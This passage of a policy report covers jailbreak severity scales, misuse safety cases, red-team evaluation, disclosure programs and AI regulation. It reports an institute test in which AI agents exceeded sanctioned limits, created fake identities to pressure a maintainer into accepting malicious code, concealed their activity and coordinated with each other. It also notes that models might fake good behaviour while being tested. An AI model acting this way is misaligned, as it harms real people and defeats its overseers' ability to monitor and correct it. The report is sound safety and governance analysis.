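| Main factors | How an attacker reaches the flaw, what exploiting it requires, and the damage to data and services | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability |
| Result | A score from 0 to 10, grouped into five bands | A level from 0 to 4 |
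| Role of other tools | None in the base score | Central |
| Adjustment | Evidence about real attacks can lower the score, and local conditions can move it either way | Upward only |

Log4Shell has a CVSS base score of 10.0, the maximum, and will keep it even though every scanner can now find the flaw. CVSS 3.1, the version current in 2021, lets an organization lower a score by only 5% when an official fix exists, which leaves Log4Shell at 9.5. This is appropriate for CVSS, because an unpatched server is as easy to take over as it was in 2021. The CJS scale instead rates what a jailbreak adds, which is nothing if it only finds a flaw that everyone already knows.

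CVSS is also easier to check. Anyone with the technical details of a flaw can work out the base score, and the US National Vulnerability Database has long published its own scores alongside those from software companies. An outsider checking a capability-gain score would need the jailbreak, access to the system, and a fair sample of other tools for comparison. A hosted AI system may also have new classifiers the next day, whereas a particular version of a program keeps its flaws and can be re-examined years later.

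In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum's proposal could have wider support, because its members include not only Anthropic, Google and Microsoft but also OpenAI, which Anthropic didn't name among its partners in July. With similar criteria, developers could agree on what they are scoring even when they disagree about a particular score. That would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how bad the Amazon bypass was.

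### Does a moving baseline hide growing risk?

A scale that compares each jailbreak with existing tools can rate every one as minor while attackers become steadily more capable. Suppose each new generation of models makes attackers 20% more productive than the last. A jailbreak of any one generation gives a small gain over existing tools, but after five generations attackers are about two and a half times as productive (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about successive releases of open-weight models.

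The baseline also depends on the least careful developer, because Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools. If a rival's model has similar abilities and weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little to what an attacker could get from that model. The jailbreak's score then falls, even though Fable 5's safeguards are no better and the public is less safe.

Even so, a moving baseline is right for an urgent decision about one product. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, taking Fable 5 offline protects nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Judging whether the industry as a whole is becoming more dangerous requires a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year. A developer could report both. The present-day jailbreak in the Log4Shell example would keep its high score for capability gain on a 2021 baseline but get zero on the current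 one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and a severity scale makes that question more pressing.

### Developers grading their own failures

Anthropic trained Fable 5's safeguards, tested the Amazon bypass, compared it with other models and judged it to be minor. That judgment may well have been right, but Anthropic also had a commercial incentive to reach it, because it had a product to put back on sale. Gleave argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have an incentive to downplay outsiders' findings and that they evaluate these reports by opaque internal methods. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and reports that even with those contacts, developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are.

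A shared scale makes disagreements more specific. In the dispute over the first claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, one side publicly called it a jailbreak and the other denied it. With published scores, the hacker could have contested the figure for capability gain by showing an output that other models can't produce. But this works only if developers publish the score on each axis and the evidence for it, because readers can't check a label like "CJS-1" or "minor" on its own.

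Companies that will have to use the scale are also writing it. Amazon's position is unusual because its researchers reported the bypass, its cloud service sells access to Fable 5, and it is helping to draft the scale. Its report is evidence that a business partner can report unwelcome findings, but it doesn't make the partners neutral graders. An outside body could score the most serious cases, or score a random sample of the minor ones to check whether developers rate them too low.

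Governments could overestimate the severity of a bypass, since an official who underestimates one may get more blame than one who overreacts. A severity scale would restrain them only if they agreed beforehand on what each level justifies. Anthropic promises to begin emergency repairs immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cripple a power grid, but its draft doesn't specify when a government should restrict a model.

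### Would the scale work outside cybersecurity?

Anthropic designed the CJS scale for cyberattacks, and two of its assumptions fit other fields much less well. The first is that help for experts matters most. The draft scale gives its highest capability-gain score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or significantly speed up experts, and lower scores to those that help only novices. In biology, developers worry a great deal about novices, as OpenAI's definition of "High" risk shows. The draft's criteria would underrate a biology jailbreak that gave serious help to novices but none to experts.

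The second assumption is that a grader can measure capability gain quickly. In cybersecurity, Anthropic could give the same code to several models and see which ones found the flaw. For biological weapons, a grader would have to rely on expert opinion or slow studies with harmless substitute tasks. An answer could come long after the developer had to decide what to do.

Breadth would also need a new definition for weapons. In hacking, a technique that works on many targets lets an attacker repeat the attack. Building a weapon may take a long series of steps but only has to succeed once, so a better measure of breadth is the share of the difficult steps that the jailbreak covers. Anthropic's draft touches on this, noting that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step.

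Cyber defenders also benefit when vulnerabilities become known, because they can repair the software. This is part of Anthropic's reason for treating the discovery of easy flaws as low-risk. It doesn't apply well to dangerous pathogens, because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be repaired. For some other kinds of misuse, comparison with existing tools is the wrong test. A system that produces sexual images of children has failed badly even if other programs can produce them too, but a scale that stops when capability gain is zero would rate the jailbreak "Informational".

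## How do test results justify a decision to release?

A severity rating describes one known bypass, but a developer deciding whether to release a system also has to allow for bypasses nobody has found, using tests that tried only some of the possible attacks. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Shah and colleagues take this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and describe two versions for misuse. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model couldn't give an attacker serious help even with its safeguards off. If the developer accepts that the model could, they can instead make a control safety case, arguing that the safeguards prevent it.

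### Five steps toward a decision

In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out a five-step process for developers who rely on safeguards. It comes with a template of questions that developers can answer as they go. The running requirement illustrates each step.

The developer first states the requirement, the attacker and any assumptions. The running requirement covers most of this, but it should also specify whether the novice may use a jailbreak published by someone else, which could replace months of searching.

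Next, the developer lists its safeguards. The AI Security Institute sorts them into three groups. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, prevent someone with access to the system from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, prevent people who would misuse the system from using it. Maintenance safeguards, such as a bounty for new jailbreaks, keep the other safeguards effective over time. No combination is standard, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about which is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

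The third step is to gather and record evidence. For the running requirement, a static suite that takes little effort to run would come first, since a system that fails it needs repair before further study. Some products would fail even this test, as Timm and colleagues report that several leading models don't yet meet their minimal standard. A system that passed would go on to expert red teaming of the whole product and a separate test of the bans. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or check what the developer gathered.

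In the fourth step, the developer writes a plan before release to reassess the safeguards, because they may not stay strong enough after launch. The developer might rerun automated attacks after every update, pay for new jailbreaks all year, and bring the expert red team back every three months.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It combines them into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute suggests giving this justification to outside reviewers to criticize and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that evaluations before release inform the conditions of release and the design of the safeguards, as well as the decision whether to release. A developer with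 doubts could, for instance, release the system only to vetted customers at first.

Few published justifications go this far. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated forum post, reviews what four developers disclosed about their safeguards for biology. According to the post, OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards are robust, though not a full safety case, and Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about safeguards.

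The five steps also do not specify how much resistance is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to connect test results to a threshold. AISI staff helped write that safety case.

### What the safety case has to show

The main claim in the example is that the AI assistant doesn't add more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which a developer could measure in deaths or dollars of damage a year. A developer whose policy speaks only of "high" or "low" risk therefore has to put a number on those words first. Clymer and colleagues rest the main claim on three others:

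- The assistant can't add serious risk except by helping novices along one known route to harm. The evidence is experts' reading of the capability tests.
- Along that route, risk stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its policies for responding to new attacks. The evidence is the red teaming, a model of the risk, and the policies themselves.
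- The safeguards will remain in place, or improve, for as long as the system is in use.

All three have to be true for the argument to hold. If the assistant could also help trained biologists build something worse, the argument would fail even if the results against novices were excellent.

### From red-team effort to delay

The red team measures how long the safeguards delay an attacker. Clymer and colleagues have each red-teamer work through the set of harmful requests, then plot the number answered against the time spent getting around safeguards. They pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and drop those who do much worse than the others. No red-teamer may own shares in the developer, since a shareholder could profit from failing to get past the safeguards.

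Several rules make the red team's task easier than a real attacker's. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, while a novice attacker needs answers in the order the project's steps must be done. Red-teamers also learn the score of every answer they submit, but a novice might discover that an answer was wrong only after weeks of work.

Bans need a separate test, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test the accounts stay open, but the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts have to estimate the delay for methods that testers can't lawfully try.

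Updating the safeguards only once a day could make the test overstate how much a jailbreak helps a novice. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use only about three answers a day, so the developer may block a new jailbreak before the novice gets much use from it. A red-teamer with the same jailbreak could collect every answer in an afternoon. The test therefore updates the safeguards after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

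The attacker in the earlier example needed 100 days with the safeguards off and another 140 for evasion with them on. Here is one invented way a test could produce the 140. A red-teamer spends 50 days finding jailbreaks and replacing those that stop working, and triggers nine bans. The second team finds that returning after a ban takes 10 days:

evasion time = 50 + 9 × 10 = 140 days

Nearly two-thirds of this delay comes from the bans. A developer that tested only its model and classifiers would have no evidence for it.

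### From delay to risk

A delay reduces risk only if it makes people give up. The definition of uplift by Clymer and colleagues can be written as:

uplift = attempts a year × damage per success × (chance of success with the protected system − chance with no system)

All the inputs in the following example are invented. Ten people a year begin a serious attempt, and a success does $1 billion of damage. Anyone who completes the work has a 5% chance of succeeding. Half of those still trying give up every 60 days, so that:

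share still trying after t days = (1/2)^(t/60)

Without any AI system, the work takes 420 days.

| | Days needed | Share of attackers who last that long | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 420 | 0.8% | $4 million |
| System with safeguards off | 100 | 31% | $157 million |
| System with safeguards on | 240 | 6% | $31 million |

The system would add $27 million a year to expected damage with its safeguards and $154 million without them. If the developer's threshold is $50 million, the developer can release the system only with its safeguards.

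This system would also meet the running requirement. But one attacker in 16 keeps going for 240 days, and these attackers account for all of the $31 million. A pass against a six-month attacker therefore doesn't show how many attackers would persist for longer, whereas the risk model at least requires the developer to estimate that number.

Differences among red-teamers matter too. Suppose one in ten needs only 20 days of evasion instead of 140. If the same is true of attackers, expected damage rises from $31 million to $41 million, although nine out of ten attackers face the same delay as before. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues use the full distribution of red-team results in the model instead of an average.

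### The least certain input

Of all these inputs, the attackers' persistence is probably the hardest to defend. Testers can measure evasion time, at least roughly, but nobody can survey people who are secretly planning mass harm about how soon they would lose interest. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts on the threat. Changing only this input gives:

| Half of the remaining attackers give up every | Uplift from the protected system |
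|---|---|
| 30 days | $2 million a year |
| 60 days | $27 million a year |
| 120 days | $81 million a year |

Doubling persistence from 60 to 120 days triples the uplift and takes it past the threshold, even though the system and the test results stay the same. Doubling the number of attempts, or the damage from each success, would only double the uplift.

The calculation is still useful if the developer starts from a level of uplift and works out how persistent attackers would have to be to reach it. In this example, the uplift reaches $50 million when half the remaining attackers give up about every 80 days. Experts who can't agree on a figure for persistence may still agree on whether it is above or below 80 days. If they can't, the developer should want a longer delay before it releases the system.

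### Responding after release

Under the policies in the example safety case, the developer releases the system only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The developer keeps testing the safeguards while the system is in use, and lets the red team look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on black markets, as a novice might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

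The developer can use the risk model to turn these policies into a specific threshold for action. With the invented numbers, uplift reaches $50 million when evasion time falls from 140 days to about 93. The developer could decide beforehand to act at 110 days, when uplift would be about $40 million. If a bounty hunter then reported a technique that cut evasion time to 100 days, the developer could respond without debating whether the report was serious enough.

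Governments had no comparable arrangement when they became worried about Claude Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials improvised and passed on their concerns through informal channels.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still had work to do after the safeguards failed. That is longer than the one month allowed for a response, but they call the one-month limit arbitrary, and a developer would have to justify its own.

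The margin is smaller with the invented numbers. In 30 days with a working universal jailbreak, an attacker can do work that would take 72 days with the safeguards on. Saving those 42 days makes the attacker about 1.6 times as likely to persist to the end of the attempt. If everyone who made an attempt that year had such a month, uplift would rise from $27 million to $47 million, just below the threshold. Two months would raise it to $79 million. A developer that promises to respond within a month therefore needs to rehearse the response, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, because a slow repair could push uplift past the threshold.

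### GovAI's proposed standard

Each developer can currently choose its own threshold, tests and format, which makes two safety cases hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate of false positives.
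2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major version of the product, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
4. Specify how safeguard requirements rise as the model provides more uplift, even within one capability tier.
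5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Set up trusted-access programs for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add other oversight wherever such a program relaxes the restrictions on the model.

SecureBio's biology benchmark illustrates why the first recommendation is to separate categories. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 requests that models should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. The best four models refused 94% to 96% of the first group. But a single topic, which the researchers keep secret, accounted for over 40% of the requests that each of these four wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. A high overall score therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who needs help with that topic. The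 results also show why the same report should include false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the questions it should have answered, the lowest share of any model.

The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness in most developers' policies, which divide capability into a few wide tiers. Anthropic, for example, has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training and another for helping experts. Successive models can become more useful to attackers without crossing the next threshold, so risk rises within a tier if the required safeguards stay the same.

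In the invented example, suppose a new model doubles the chance that someone who finishes the work succeeds, from 5% to 10%, but stays in the same tier. With the old safeguards, uplift would be $59 million a year, above the threshold. Since half the remaining attackers give up every 60 days, another 60 days of delay would bring expected damage back to $31 million. If the new model also cut the work from 100 days to 60, the safeguards would have to add a further 40 days. In total, the required evasion time would rise from 140 days to 240.

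GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would summarize whether a product's safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker. A single level would be easier for a government or customer to use than a long report, but it could hide one weak safeguard, much as an overall refusal score hides one neglected topic. GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model, and it offers only a preliminary framework for access controls and monitoring, which accounted for most of the delay in the invented example. The proposal would make release decisions much easier to compare, but developers and governments would still have to agree on how much risk to accept.

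### Do tests before release predict misuse?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful task at all, which red teaming can show with one success. Performance is how well, cheaply and reliably it does the task compared with other tools. Observed use is whether anyone uses it that way. A system can pass from one stage to the next or stop at any of them.

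In an early study of biological risk, researchers reported in 2023 that students at MIT had got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The study attracted attention from policymakers, but it showed only that misuse was plausible, because it didn't compare the chatbots with a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry say that later studies that measured uplift gave less clear results.

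Performance on a written test may also not carry over to a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial, published in February 2026, in which novices tried laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The models produced no statistically significant improvement overall. But so many people in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and there were signs of improvement on individual steps. The result is a reason to doubt that a model's high score on a biology exam means it could help a novice make a weapon, though it is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models.

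Testers can also look for the wrong misuse. Goldstein and Sastry imagine testers who worry that terrorists will use a language model to design a new chemical, but the terrorists instead use it to plan the timing and logistics of an ordinary attack. They also give a real example from computer security. In the 1980s, US officials feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

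Bypasses found after launch are a more direct check on safeguard tests. Amazon's researchers reported a bypass of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, which shows that testing before launch had either missed at least one technique or not led to a fix. The bypass isn't evidence that an attacker used the technique to cause harm. In Goldstein and Sastry's scheme, it falls under plausibility, while the argument over what weaker models could do was about performance.

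### What threat reports leave out

The most direct evidence of misuse comes from developers, who can see what people ask their systems to do. Several now publish threat reports on the misuse they detect. A good report can correct a threat model by showing who misuses the system, for what, and how often. For instance, if most of the accounts a developer banned belonged to experienced criminals, the developer would need to re-examine a safety case that covered only novices.

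A report can't show how much misuse occurred, because it includes only what the developer noticed:

detected cases = actual cases × share detected

If a developer reports 40 cases of misuse, the true number is about 50 if its monitoring catches 80% of cases, but about 1,000 if it catches 4%. A rise from 40 reported cases to 80 the next year could mean that misuse doubled or that the monitoring caught twice the share of it. Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no outside party verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. A developer could make its reports far more informative by publishing the share of simulated misuse that its monitoring catches.

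The missing cases are probably also different from the ones in the report. Someone whose jailbreak fools the classifiers may also fool the monitoring, especially if the monitoring relies on the same classifiers, so the detected cases are likely to underrepresent skilled attackers. Collecting more reports doesn't remove this bias. Goldstein and Sastry cite an argument from research on cyberattack records that more data can even make it worse.

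The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has no logs of its use, so investigators have to rely on criminal forums, leaked conversations, interviews and other public traces. A lack of reported misuse is therefore even less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

A year without a successful attack is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. In the invented example, the expected number of successful attacks a year is 0.03 with the safeguards and about 0.16 without them. The chance of a year with no successful attacks is therefore 97% with the safeguards and 85% without them. Because a developer would most likely see no successful attacks either way, it can't use that record as evidence that its safeguards work.

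### How far to trust the estimate

Critics can fairly call the attacker numbers guesses. Clymer and colleagues themselves call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The capability test results used in the model are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* finds that models have rapidly reached the top scores on public biology benchmarks, that the implications for real risk are unclear, and that developers disclose little about many of their other tests.

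Defenders of risk models reply that every release decision involves such guesses, and a model makes them visible. A committee that calls the risk "acceptable" has also made assumptions about how many attackers exist and how soon they give up, but nobody can check them. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't make the resulting figure accurate. A developer that reports an uplift of $27 million a year without a range would be misleading its readers.

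Choosing cautious values helps, but combining several can overstate the risk. If the developer in the example doubled its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success, the uplift would be eight times as high, or $219 million, and the same safeguards would fail by a wide margin. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too cautious risk "crying wolf". It is better to vary one input at a time and concentrate on those that could reverse the decision.

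Another objection is that a test differs from real use. Far more people look for jailbreaks after a release than any developer could hire, and they share what they find. Clymer and colleagues answer this by giving their red team more skill, information and feedback than a novice would have, and by continuing the test after release with a public bounty. These measures address most of the difference between red-teamers and users, but not the possibility that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. They dismissed that possibility partly because the models of early 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to establish this again for every new model.

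Results also expire, and not only because of new attacks. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and repeated the test with the same requests on July 2:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

These requests used no jailbreaks, so the changes came from the systems and not from cleverer attackers. As Gemini improved, the source of its refusals also changed, with none coming from a filter in the interface in May and almost all in July. Within weeks, a buyer who relied on the May results would have been wrong about three of the four products, and their reason for picking Grok over Gemini would no longer have held.

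Continuous testing is a reasonable answer for a hosted system. The AI Security Institute lists new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can change what a model's users are able to do, and a developer can test again whenever one is discovered. But this only works if the developer can change or withdraw the product, which isn't possible with an open-weight model. The safety case for an open-weight model has to cover every attack invented while copies are in use, so the developer needs either a much larger safety margin at release or a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

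## Who does the testing, and under what rules?

Developers usually decide who may gather the evidence for a safety case. They choose which outsiders get access to a model before release, which safeguards those outsiders can switch off, and often what they may publish afterwards. Laws in Europe and the United States have begun to require some testing or disclosure, but none of them sets a measurable level of resistance to misuse that a system must reach.

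### Four kinds of tester

The table shows typical arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

| Tester | Access | Time | Incentives | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Everything, including parameters and logs | All of development, under pressure from launch dates | Its employer wants to release the product | The employer decides |
| Government institute | Often a version with safeguards off, by agreement | Often a short period before release | No product to sell, but it answers to politicians | Considerable, apart from sensitive details |
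| Nonprofit or commercial tester | Anything from a customer account to an unreleased model | Whatever the contract or budget allows | Needs developers' cooperation, and sometimes their money | Wide for public products, narrow under contract |
| Independent researcher | A customer account, or a place in a bounty program | Unlimited but often unpaid | Reputation, prize money, public concern | Wide outside bounty programs, very narrow inside them |

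Government institutes come closest to combining good access with independence. The UK's AI Security Institute argues that state-backed testers can also draw on national security expertise. But their access is not guaranteed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but a delay that long could use up most of the time for testing before a launch.

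The US Commerce Department's testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The request makes the center's verdicts easier to doubt, especially on a company that the administration favors or dislikes, though it isn't evidence that anyone changed a test result.

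Other testers often have to choose between greater access and freedom to publish. FAR.AI could publish its leaderboard without anyone's permission because it attacked services that anyone can pay to use. A firm that tests an unreleased model sees more but usually agrees to limits on what it reveals. Even testers with good access have little influence over repairs. Gleave, whose organization does such work, reports that developers alone decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee they will act on a finding.

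### What each level of access permits

A tester with an ordinary customer account faces the same identity checks, filters and bans as an attacker, so this is the only kind of access that tests the whole system. But a refusal doesn't show how close the attack came to working.

Seeing a classifier's scores helps testers improve their attacks. Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores 50 or more, and two attempts score 95 and 55. A customer sees two identical refusals, but a tester who can see the scores knows that the second attempt nearly worked and can build on it. If testers with this advantage still fail, that is stronger evidence that the filter works. If they succeed, the result is harder to interpret, because a customer without the scores might not have found the same attack.

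With the filters off, a tester can measure the model's trained refusals separately. A version trained not to refuse shows what the model can do. Access to the parameters lets the tester retrain the model. For a hosted system, this mainly shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

The running requirement calls for two of these levels of access, because testers attack from customer accounts but grade each answer by comparing it with the unprotected model's answer. An outside tester with only a customer account could get an answer to every request and still not know whether the system had failed. The developer could supply the unprotected model's answers, but the tester would then have to trust that they came from the same model at full strength.

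### A test that reached real people

A model with its safeguards off can also do damage during the test. In July 2026, the UK institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, to compare two simulated networks. It gave the AI agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and used its status as a trusted partner to switch off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent also left public messages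 offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

Of the ten runs, nine used Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one used GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

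Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, so this was misalignment, not misuse. But misuse testers use the conditions that made it possible when they measure capability. In some runs, the institute's faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits, though agents sometimes broke out of those limits even with correct instructions. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but the institute noticed them only on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute then stopped every run within an hour.

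The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent. Muncaster (2026) notes in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed similar incidents in their own tests.

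The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October 1 it had made three changes and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. These precautions are sensible, but an agent with restricted internet access may achieve less than a real attacker's agent would, so the results could understate the danger.

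### How researchers report a jailbreak

Most people who find jailbreaks work for neither a developer nor a government. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, described their options in August 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both ran bounty programs, which worked roughly like this:

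1. The researcher applies and waits for the developer to accept them.
2. They sign a confidentiality agreement.
3. They submit the jailbreak, and the developer grades it against criteria the researcher can't see.
4. The developer decides whether to pay, what to repair and when.
5. The researcher stays silent unless the developer consents to publication. Anthropic's rules apply this even to jailbreaks it has already fixed.

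The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness, which is a serious gap because a jailbreak for one model often works on others. Some researchers refuse to sign them. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that OpenAI's bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 silenced participants, gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a report, and left everyone else with no responsible way to disclose a jailbreak.

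Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open, but it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the openness to outside pressure after the government's action against Fable 5, rather than to any difference in risk. They are probably right about the pressure, but secrecy is also easier to justify for weapons, because nobody can patch people against a pathogen the way they patch software. That is a reason to keep the harmful answers secret, but it doesn't justify hiding a jailbreak's existence after the developer has fixed it.

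Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offered less, excluding jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give users no way to describe the jailbreak method. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after emailing xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

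Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but this promise, known as safe harbor, may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security program. Developers have legal worries too, because a record of a reported jailbreak could later help someone sue them for negligence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that this worry may explain some of the developers' silence, but they have no direct evidence, and understaffed safety teams could produce the same silence.

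### Proposals for better reporting

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to make four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They should also allow reports to governments and to other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.
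- Bounty programs should run all year and cover cyberattacks as well as weapons.
- Developers should routinely share jailbreak data and repairs with one another.

For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and coordinate publication after a period of secrecy. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process, though developers can still ignore these reports.

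A clearinghouse would prevent one developer from hiding a problem that affects several. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which thieves would want. A period of secrecy is useful only if a repair follows. Nobody can repair the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so there may never be a safe time to publish a serious jailbreak for one.

### What the rules require in December 2026

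A duty to test a system is different from a duty to make it resist attack. A developer could meet the first by testing the system carefully, finding that it fails, and recording the failure.

| Rule | Legal force | Testing | Required resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for models with "systemic risk" | Adversarial testing required | No stated level, but developers must mitigate the risks |
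| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Required of signatories, usually with outside evaluators | "Sufficient" robustness, by criteria the developer sets |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary guidance | Recommended | No fixed level |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Government tests with early access | None published |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers must disclose how they assess catastrophic risk | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
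| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act as adopted let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, developers have one way to comply in the Safety and Security Chapter of the Code of Practice. This chapter comes closest to imposing a duty to resist attack. Signatories agree that their safeguards will withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and retraining, and that they will go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, though each developer defines "acceptable" for itself. METR's *Example Safety and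 Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, shows the kind of document that results, with sections on the effectiveness of mitigations, the qualifications of test teams and the use of outside assessors.

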